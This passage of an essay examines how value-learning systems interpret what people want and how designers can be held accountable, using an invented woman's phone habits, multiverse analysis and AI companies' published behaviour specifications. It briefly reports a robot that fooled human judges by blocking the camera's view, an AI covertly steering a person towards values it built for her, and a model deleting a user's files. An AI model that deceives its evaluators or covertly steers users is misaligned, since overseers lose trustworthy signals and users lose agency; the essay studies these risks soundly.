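Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem leaves open whether something in Nora's brain favours B or C. Armstrong's plan relies on this, because he defines partial preferences as parts of a person's mental models. He calls this definition a normative assumption, since no one has to count those parts of the brain as what Nora wants.

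Suppose a neuroscientist suspects that a pattern of activity in Nora's brain is a wish to sleep. To show that the pattern is about sleep at all, the neuroscientist could check whether it helps predict when Nora sleeps or sees her bed. Armstrong recommends this kind of test, but he warns that a sufficiently complicated combination of brain measurements can match almost anything. The neuroscientist therefore has to assume some limit on how complicated the combination may be.

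She must also show that the pattern is a want and not an expectation, a worry or a memory. She could start with people whose wants nobody disputes, such as thirsty people asking for water, and look for a similar state in Nora. This assumes that wanting looks much the same in clear and doubtful cases, a reasonable scientific assumption that further research could test.

But there may be several such states. One might make thirsty people reach for the glass, and another might make them glad afterwards that they drank. When someone is thirsty, both concern water, so either would seem a good sign of wanting. After a hard day, the first might draw Nora to the video, while the second might make her glad afterwards if she slept instead. The scan would show both, and the neuroscientist would still need a reason to call one of them what Nora wants.

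The stronger state isn't necessarily the right one. In *Mind-making practices* (2015), the philosopher Victoria McGeer treats values as desires that a person thinks she ought to have and tries to live by. Philosophers commonly hold that these may move her less than her other desires. A neuroscientist who ranked Nora's wants by how strongly they drove her behaviour could easily miss the ones she values most.

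Evidence from the brain could still settle a good deal. Researchers can give volunteers a goal, such as holding back from pressing a button, and observe the brain when a tired volunteer fails. They know what the volunteer was trying to do because they told her. C would become much more plausible if Nora's brain looked the same on her late nights, with an active wish to stop and weakened control, and much less plausible if there were no trace of that wish. Designers would then know far more about how her late nights happen, but they might still have to decide whether an urge she disowns should count. Armstrong gives the example of someone who is afraid of flying and wishes she weren't. A scan could confirm her fear without showing whether a system should book her on a train.

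### Doing without true values

In *Goodhart*, the last post in the series *Reducing Goodhart*, Charlie Steiner advises designers to stop looking for a person's true values. He regards people as physical systems that others can model in several ways, and he thinks that preferences belong to the models. Two observers might agree on every fact about a reluctant addict but disagree about whether he wants heroin. Steiner thinks a good system models people as they want to be modelled.

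He describes three ways a system can fail. It may model people in ways they disapprove of, or settle conflicts between models in a way they dislike. It may also change the world so much that it no longer makes sense to attribute preferences to anyone.

This affects how a system should handle disagreement between interpretations. Steiner imagines ten models of a person's taste in food. Nine of them give a meal 2 out of 10, while the tenth gives it 1,000 out of 10. The average is 101.8, so a system that averaged the scores would serve this meal rather than one that all ten models rated 10. Steiner accepts that averaging would make sense if one of the models were true and nobody knew which. If none of them is true, he thinks designers can treat the disagreement as a warning and give more weight to the pessimistic models.

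Steiner's standard is circular, because a system has to interpret people before it can learn how they want to be interpreted. He admits this and finds it acceptable. He thinks people can want an AI to reason about them in a particular way, with no deeper justification. He also doesn't believe there is a single correct answer, so on his view designers only have to arrive at one of the many sets of values that could be attributed to a person.

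The circle does exclude some interpretations. If a system listens to Nora only at midnight, and at midnight she tells it to listen to her at breakfast, it fails by its own standard. But a system that treats her complaints as noise will register no serious objection from her. If Nora trusts only her current mood, a system that listens to her at breakfast and one that listens at midnight will both pass by their own standards. Designers still have to choose where the system starts, and Steiner's list of unsolved problems includes how simple that starting point can be.

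People can also approve of something because they have misunderstood it. Steiner mentions an experiment in which people tried to train a robot to pick up a ball by judging its attempts. The robot learned to fool them by putting its hand between the camera and the ball.

A reader of the first post in the series questioned whether Steiner had shown that true values don't exist. Steiner had pointed out that inferring someone's preferences depends on what counts as part of the person, how to handle inconsistencies and how to extend her preferences to new situations, and said there was no privileged way to settle these questions. The reader replied that this made a good description of her preferences hard to find, but didn't show that none existed. Steiner answered that he was mostly arguing against the assumption that people have a utility function to compare a system with, and agreed that he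 needed to state his claim more clearly.

The reader's objection seems right. Nobody can count the fish in the sea, but there is still a definite number of them. To show that there is nothing to find, Steiner would need to establish what Dennett stipulated about Ella, that rival interpretations would still fit all the evidence. In the final post he says that true values would be no foundation for value learning if the exact state of his brain allowed different inferences about what he wants, but he doesn't prove that it would allow them.

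Much of Steiner's practical advice applies whether or not Nora has true values. A designer who believes that she has them but can't identify them can also only compare one interpretation with another. The two views differ more over what to do next, because someone who believes in true values has a reason to keep looking for them, and to average the interpretations in the meantime. Another reader observed that the future may sometimes offer only unfamiliar options, especially if AI systems invent new technologies. If the interpretations disagree about all the options, Steiner's warning to avoid those they disagree about doesn't help anyone choose.

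### People who come to fit an interpretation

So far, Nora's wants have stayed the same while other people tried to work them out. McGeer doubts that ordinary life works like this. She argues that people attribute beliefs and desires to one another mainly to hold themselves and others to shared standards of what it makes sense to think, want and do, and that prediction is a useful by-product.

She compares this with chess. Experienced players understand each other's moves because they have all learned to play by the same rules and strategies. If an opponent moves a bishop like a knight, a player tells him that he can't do that, or finds out that she made the mistake herself. She doesn't devise a new theory of what rules he might be following. People similarly ask a friend who acts strangely to explain herself, and expect her to change if she can't.

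Researchers have often studied autistic people's difficulty in understanding others. In support of her view, McGeer points out that non-autistic people have just as much difficulty understanding autistic people. If understanding people were only a matter of detecting their mental states, non-autistic people, who are supposed to be good at it, should do better. On McGeer's account, people understand each other less well when they have learned to follow different norms.

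McGeer's account also changes what it means to ask Nora what she wants. McGeer thinks people speak with authority about their own minds because they are partly deciding what they think and want as they speak. When Nora says "I want to stop at eleven", she may be deciding when to stop and giving herself something to live up to, as well as reporting what she already wants.

The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki calls this kind of influence mindshaping. Peters (2018), in *The complementarity of mindshaping and mindreading*, describes Zawidzki and McGeer's claim that people think about one another's minds primarily to shape them, so that they can coordinate more easily. Peters argues that shaping minds and reading them work together. This seems likely in Nora's case, because a friend who had no idea what she was like would have little chance of influencing her.

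A phone that locks at eleven makes Nora stop watching, but it doesn't necessarily make her want to stop. *Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?*, a Cognition and Culture discussion of Zawidzki's theory, insists that mindshaping has to change a person's mind and not merely her behaviour. A daily message congratulating Nora on keeping to her bedtime might do that.

Suppose that Nora is undecided and regrets half of her late nights. One phone treats her as C describes and sends her a sympathetic reminder whenever she stays up. Another treats her as B describes and offers her a playlist because she has earned it. If she moves a tenth of the remaining way towards her phone's description of her each month, after a year she will regret about 86 per cent of her late nights with the first phone and about 14 per cent with the second. The numbers are invented, but each company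 would have genuine evidence that it had understood her, even though both started with the same woman.

This effect has limits. No playlist would make Nora want above all to win the Tour de France, and the reminders might irritate her so much that she stayed up later. The effect matters most where her wants are unsettled, which is also where designers most need evidence. They could get better evidence by asking her what she wants before the feature starts and by comparing her with people who never had it.

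Armstrong saw that people tend to reject any account of their values that a machine gives them, so he suggested involving them in constructing the account. He also raised the possibility that an AI might subtly steer someone towards the utility function it had built for her, if its designers were confident that the function was safe. A reader warned that people who discovered the steering would trust the system less. But a system whose steering went unnoticed would meet Steiner's standard, because people would sincerely approve of how it interpreted them.

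In McGeer's account, people shape each other. If Joan tells Ruth that Ruth really wants to learn Italian, Ruth can argue, and Joan may change her mind. Nora can object to a reminder too, but her phone will keep treating her the same way unless its designers have made it respond to her objections.

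## Making the choice accountable

If Nora thinks her phone has misunderstood her, she can write to the company and ask why. The company may answer carefully, send a standard reply, or ignore her. If the company were accountable to her, someone would have to explain the choice and might face consequences for making it badly.

### The parts of accountability

Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, wanted a way to tell whether European Union officials were accountable to anyone. He complained that the word "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a journalist, a court or a parliament,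 and need not be the actor's boss.

Bovens wrote about public authorities, but anyone can ask the same things about a company that builds a value learner:

- Who chose the interpretation?
- Who may demand reasons for it?
- By what standard will they judge those reasons?
- What can happen if the reasons are bad?

Bovens doesn't list the standard separately, but *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes a definition by the political scientist Johan Olsen that includes setting and applying standards. Without an agreed standard, the company could give Nora a reason, but neither of them could say whether it was good enough.

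For Bovens, being held to account differs from merely providing information because it can lead to consequences. These consequences can be informal. Edith Cresson, a European commissioner accused of nepotism, had to appear in court, but the bad publicity alone did great damage to her reputation and career. The forum doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. In many countries an ombudsman can't punish anyone but can still be very effective at getting wrongs corrected.

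On this definition, a company that only publishes a description of its system isn't accountable, because it may not have to answer anyone's questions about the system. A company that only consults customers before a launch isn't accountable either, because it doesn't have to justify what it then does.

Bovens traces the word "accountability" to the reign of William I, who in 1085 made England's property holders render a count of their possessions. Today people expect authorities to account to citizens. Nora's phone company is still closer to William's arrangement, because it has a record of her evenings and working hours while she has no record of how it interprets them.

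### How a claim of discovery avoids the questions

Suppose the company tells Nora that, according to its data, she likes to relax with videos after a hard day. This makes the engineers' choice sound like a measurement of Nora. If she asks whether it is accurate, the company can truthfully reply that its model was right about 95 of her 100 evenings, but interpretation C, which treats those late nights as lapses, was right about just as many.

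Even if the company's interpretation is correct, the engineers chose it before they knew it was. Nora can reasonably ask why they assumed that people do what they want apart from random slips, and why they thought a wrongly locked phone was worse than a lost night's sleep. Those questions are about the engineers' decisions, so citing the data doesn't answer them.

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, accepts part of this point. Its published Model Spec describes how it wants its models to behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company explains that what counts as "helpful and safe" comes from "inherently value-laden decision-making", and that greater intelligence alone won't lead models to the right trade-offs.

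### Saying what counts as an error

Designers can begin by writing down which behaviour their system treats as noise, and why. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev similarly ask economists to state their values. For Nora's phone, one sentence might be enough: "We treat late nights after long working days as probable lapses, because most customers we surveyed said they regretted them." Nora could then reply that she differs from most customers, which she couldn't do if the assumption appeared only in the code.

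Designers could record this on an existing form. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposed that designers of reinforcement learning systems document the reward function before release, because there was no established way to audit such systems. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) provides a template, with spaces for the system's owner, the dates when the reward function is active and a contact. Designers also state the system's goal and explain why they didn't use an alternative, such as handwritten rules. But a company could write "help customers to sleep well" as its goal without mentioning which of Nora's evenings it counts as mistakes, so a Reward Report for a value learner would need an extra line for that.

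It also helps to separate misunderstanding a person's request from making a mistake while carrying it out. OpenAI (2025), in an older version of the Model Spec, listed these as different risks. Its example of a misunderstanding is a model that deletes all of a user's files when she asks it to clean up her desktop. OpenAI suggested that models work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask questions where necessary. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the October 2026 version with its predecessor and reports that OpenAI now puts both risks under failures that originate with the model. He would have kept them apart, and anyone trying to hold the company to account has a reason to agree, because a user whose files were deleted needs to know which kind of failure occurred in order to find the right remedy.

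A written statement can be vague, or can misdescribe what the system has learned. A company might sincerely write that its phones discourage lapses when the software has learned to discourage any video that uses a lot of battery.

### Reporting what other choices would have produced

Nora would learn from the statement which choice the designers made, but not whether it mattered. To find out, the designers could use multiverse analysis, which psychologists developed after researchers had trouble reproducing many published findings. An analyst lists the plausible options at each step of a study, runs every combination and reports the whole range of results.

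In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) applied the method to machine learning. Using American census data, they built models to predict which people on low incomes had public health insurance. They varied nine design decisions, such as whether the model could use a person's race, whether to sort ages into bands and how high a score had to be to count as a "yes". Each decision had between two and five options, which made 61,440 combinations.

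They then measured how differently each model treated racial groups, using the largest gap between groups in the rate of correct or of wrong "yes" predictions. A score of 0 means no gap, and 1 is the worst possible score. The 61,440 scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1. Most of the models did about equally well on one common measure of performance, so a designer who looked only at that measure would have had little reason to prefer a fair model to an unfair one. Engineers who judge B and C by how well they predict Nora's evenings are in the same position.

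Simson and colleagues also tested each model in 28 ways without changing the model itself. Some tests compared white people with everyone else, for example, while others compared every group separately or included only people in Los Angeles. For 94.51 per cent of the models, the fairness score varied by at least 0.9 across the tests. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 on the original test and a perfect 0 on another. A company that wanted its model to look fair could report only the second test.

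These figures probably exaggerate how much reasonable people would disagree. Some of the tests left out small racial groups. The researchers included this practice to show its effects, and they strongly advise against it. Other tests took the largest gap between any two groups, and the smallest group made up only about 0.01 per cent of the data, so a few unusual cases in it could produce a very large gap.

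Nora's engineers could run a much smaller analysis of whether to lock her phone after hard days, varying three decisions. The first is how to count her unclear answers at breakfast. The probability that her late nights are lapses might be 0.4 if they count those answers as contentment, 0.6 if they leave them out and 0.8 if they count them as regret. The second is how the harm of a wrong lock (h) compares with the benefit of a right one (b), and the third is whether overruling her does further harm (d). The threshold probability for locking is (h + d) / (h + b), and with these invented numbers the phone should lock in 8 of the 18 combinations.

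| Decision | Option | Combinations in which the phone locks |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear answers | Count as contentment | 1 of 6 |
| | Leave out | 3 of 6 |
| | Count as regret | 4 of 6 |
| Harm of a wrong lock and benefit of a right one | 3 and 1 | 1 of 6 |
| | 1 and 1 | 2 of 6 |
| | 1 and 3 | 5 of 6 |
| Overruling Nora | Further cost of 1 | 2 of 9 |
| | No further cost | 6 of 9 |

The comparison of harm with benefit makes the most difference, so the company should ask Nora how much a wrongly locked phone would bother her before it spends money on a better model of her evenings.

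But 8 out of 18 isn't the probability that locking is right. An engineer could lower the proportion by adding two more options with a high harm, without learning anything about Nora. The main weakness of multiverse analysis is that someone has to decide which options are plausible, so designers should publish their list of options and let others add to it.

### Letting the person see and correct the interpretation

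Nora knows things about her evenings that no outside expert does, so the phone should show her how it interprets them and let her object. OpenAI now describes something similar. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which it published on 29 October 2026, says that models need to understand people's intentions and values, not just interpret specific instructions. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes one of OpenAI's examples, in which a user wants help comparing job offers. The model may take into account that the user once mentioned wanting predictable hours, provided it makes this assumption visible and lets the user correct it.

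The new Spec also warns, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes that applies directly to Nora, that a model undermines a person's agency when it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", as OpenAI argues. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that she could regret it. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

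Under this rule, a phone could remind Nora at eleven that she often regrets staying up, but it couldn't lock itself just because it predicted that she would be grateful in the morning. OpenAI has therefore settled who decides, but not whether B or C is true. The rule is less helpful if Nora asked for the lock at breakfast and wants it removed at midnight, because she has made both decisions herself and the phone isn't predicting either. Mowshowitz complains more broadly that many of the update's new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they give little guidance on hard cases.

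People can only correct assumptions that they notice. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the new guidance on context, models should use what they know about a user silently or naturally when they can. This will often make conversation more pleasant, but it is hard to combine with showing the user every assumption. A model that recommended the job with predictable hours without stating its assumptions might have relied on something she said two years ago and no longer believes.

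The phone also has to act on her correction and not record it as another lapse. Even then, correcting her own phone one evening at a time can't fix an assumption the engineers built into every phone they sold. For that, she needs someone who can question the engineers.

### Finding a judge who doesn't profit

The phone company earns more when its customers watch more videos. If it is also the only judge of whether Nora wants to watch them, it will find it easy to decide that she does. In Bovens's terms, the company would be both the actor and the forum, so there would be no accountability relationship.

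OpenAI has publicly committed to optimising its models' answers for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". But someone has to choose between B and C to decide whether Nora's late nights are "non-beneficial". OpenAI approves changes to the Model Spec through an internal process that involves many departments. It has also published tests, called Model Spec Evals, that check whether its models behave as the document describes. Outsiders can look at those tests, although OpenAI wrote both the tests and the Model Spec.

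Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a comparable arrangement. Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, observes that the document Anthropic calls Claude's constitution gives final authority to the company's own "legitimate decision-making processes." The businesses that build products with Claude come next, followed by the people who use those products.

An outside judge would help, but might see only what the company chose to show. The model whose unfairness score fell from 0.638 to 0 would have passed an audit if its makers had been free to pick the test. An auditor should choose the test before seeing any results, or ask for the results of every test. Outsiders may also have their own interests. A sleep clinic looking for patients would have as much reason to favour C as the phone company has to favour B.

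### Reasons that other people could accept

Anyone judging the designers' choice needs a standard, and the idea of public reason, from political philosophy, could supply one. It holds that justifications should appeal to principles that all reasonable people could accept. In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018), the computer scientist Reuben Binns argued that organisations owe justifications of this kind to the people their automated systems make decisions about. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel applied a similar idea to AI in general. He thought designers should look for fair principles that people could endorse despite their moral disagreements, rather than for the one true morality.

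Suppose the phone company says it locks phones because self-discipline is a virtue. Customers who don't share this view have no reason to accept the lock. It would be better for the company to say that it uses reminders unless Nora asks for more, because she can easily ignore a reminder but not a lock. People could accept that reason whether or not they admire self-discipline.

The standard rules out some reasons, but it may leave more than one answer. Two people may agree that sleep matters and that adults should run their own lives, and still disagree about whether a wrong lock does three times as much harm as a right one does good. Someone also has to decide who counts as reasonable, and a company could dismiss anyone who objected as unreasonable.

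Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked around 1,000 Americans to supply principles for Constitutional AI, a method of training a model on a written list of principles. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI*. According to *C3AI* (2025), a later study of such constitutions, the researchers used a voting system to collect guidelines for how an AI should behave and selected some based on the votes. They then grouped and rewrote these by hand as principles, trained a model on them and evaluated it. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis of these methods, the model performed at least as well as one trained on Anthropic's own principles.

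This shows that a company can use public input to train a model without making it noticeably worse. It is much weaker evidence that the public controlled the result. Four of the researchers turned the participants' statements into the final constitution, and different researchers might have grouped the statements differently. *C3AI* also points out that no one had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. In addition, a vote records how many people accept a principle but not why, so someone in the minority receives a result without a justification.

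Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* criticizes such exercises as little more than "market research", because the companies alone decide whether and how to use the input. Bovens's definition supports this criticism, because the participants advised Anthropic but had no power to make it explain itself afterwards.

### What the published documents cover

A company's account of how it wants a system to treat people may differ from what the system learned in training. OpenAI calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation", meaning it describes the behaviour the company wants but omits most details of how to produce it. OpenAI trains and tests its models against the document, but usually writes it to be up to three months ahead of their behaviour. Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that current models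 don't yet fully reflect the latest version.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is also a statement of intentions, but the company uses it directly in training. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the document describes, and promises to be open about the differences. It asks Claude to care about people's "deep interests and intentions" and to treat them as adults who can determine what is good for them. These aims usually fit together, but if Nora asks for another video at midnight, caring about her deep interests might lead Claude to mention her bedtime, while treating her as an adult might lead it simply to find her one.

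| Document | What it describes | How it affects what a system learns |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Intended behaviour | OpenAI trains and tests models against it |
| Claude's constitution | Intended values and behaviour | Anthropic uses it in training |
| The public's constitution | Principles selected by vote | Researchers trained an experimental model on it |
| A Reward Report | The reward function a system optimises | None; it records what designers have chosen |

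A completed Reward Report would come closest to showing Nora how a system had interpreted her, because it describes the numbers the system is optimized to increase. The other three documents influence what a model learns, but the model could learn something different from what they describe. None of them replaces checking what a trained system treats as a person's wants. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies have had little independent guidance on how to write such documents.

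### A disclosure for Nora's phone

In this invented example, Nora's phone company has decided to remind her at eleven and not to lock her phone. The company could put most of what she needs on one page.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What does the phone do? | If Nora worked past 7 p.m., it shows a reminder at eleven. It never locks unless she has set up a lock herself. |
| What does the company assume? | There is a 60 per cent chance that her late nights after hard days are lapses. This figure comes from a survey of other customers. |
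| What is still unknown? | Her 100 evenings fit a wish to relax just as well. Her clear answers at breakfast are evenly divided. |
| What counts as an error? | Reminding her when she wants to watch, or not reminding her when she wants to stop. The company treats these as equally bad. It treats a wrong lock as three times as bad as a right one is good. |
| Would other choices change the result? | Yes. The phone would lock in 8 of the 18 combinations tested. |
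| Who profits? | The company does when she watches more, so it profits from leaving the phone unlocked. |
| How can she object? | She can turn off the reminder or tell the phone that she meant to stay up. Either will change what it does the next evening. |
| Who is responsible? | The head of product approved these settings on 1 March. A consumer ombudsman can demand the reasons, publish a finding and refer the case to the regulator, which can impose a fine. |

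Nora could use this page to point out that the 60 per cent describes other people. The ombudsman might notice that the company profits from its own estimate of harm. If the two values were reversed, the phone would lock. The company would then have to defend its estimate, perhaps by showing how customers reacted when it tried the lock. The company can write most of the page itself, but the last row requires an outsider with real power over the company.

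### Objections to relying on disclosure

A company could publish all this and carry on as before. OpenAI says it treats it as a serious bug when training has taught a model to behave inconsistently with the Model Spec, but that it may correct either the behaviour or the document. Correcting the document can be reasonable, since a rule may turn out to be foolish, but a standard doesn't bind a company that can always rewrite it to match its product.

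Disclosure still makes it easier for other people to impose consequences. OpenAI argues that a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature, and that published rules force it to make changes openly. A journalist could compare two versions of the phone company's page and ask why "probable lapse" had become "relaxation" in the week the company started selling advertisements. Public criticism is a weaker sanction than a fine, and it will hardly trouble a company whose customers have nowhere else to go. For systems that people can't easily leave, disclosure needs to be backed by a regulator or a court.

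Another objection is that designers make too many small choices to justify them all. Simson and colleagues varied only nine decisions, and these could affect fairness in 511 ways, alone or in combination. But three of those effects explained about 77 per cent of the variation in fairness: how the researchers divided the data between training and testing, where they set the threshold for a "yes", and the combination of the two. Designers could justify the few choices that matter most and list the rest.

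They would have to find those choices by testing, because intuition is unreliable. Few people would have guessed that how the data were divided would matter more than whether the model could use a person's race. Testing a small sample of the possible combinations may be enough. When Simson and colleagues analysed random samples of only 1 per cent of the combinations, about 614 models each, their estimates of how much each decision mattered had an average correlation of 0.996 with those from the full set. The samples were much worse at ranking the minor decisions, for which the rank correlation was only 0.53. These results come from one prediction task, and in a value learner the important choices might be more numerous or harder to list.

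Public input raises a different worry, that other people will decide what Nora wants. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the collective constitution as a kind of majority rule. Suppose 700 of 1,000 people vote for phones to treat late nights as lapses. If the company builds this into every phone, Nora will have to live with C because of what her neighbours want for themselves, even if B describes her perfectly.

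The public could instead decide whether companies may ever lock a phone without the owner's consent, and leave each owner to say what her own late nights mean. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly has a few rules that users can't override and a larger number of defaults that they can. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct the models within them, and users direct the models within the developers' limits. A public body could set some of the outer boundaries instead.

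Someone would still have to settle which questions the public should decide and which Nora should. The public has a stronger claim where one person's settings affect others, as when a driver's navigation system sends her past a school, than over what Nora watches alone in bed. It also has some claim over default settings, because many people never change the ones on their phones, and the company would otherwise choose for them.
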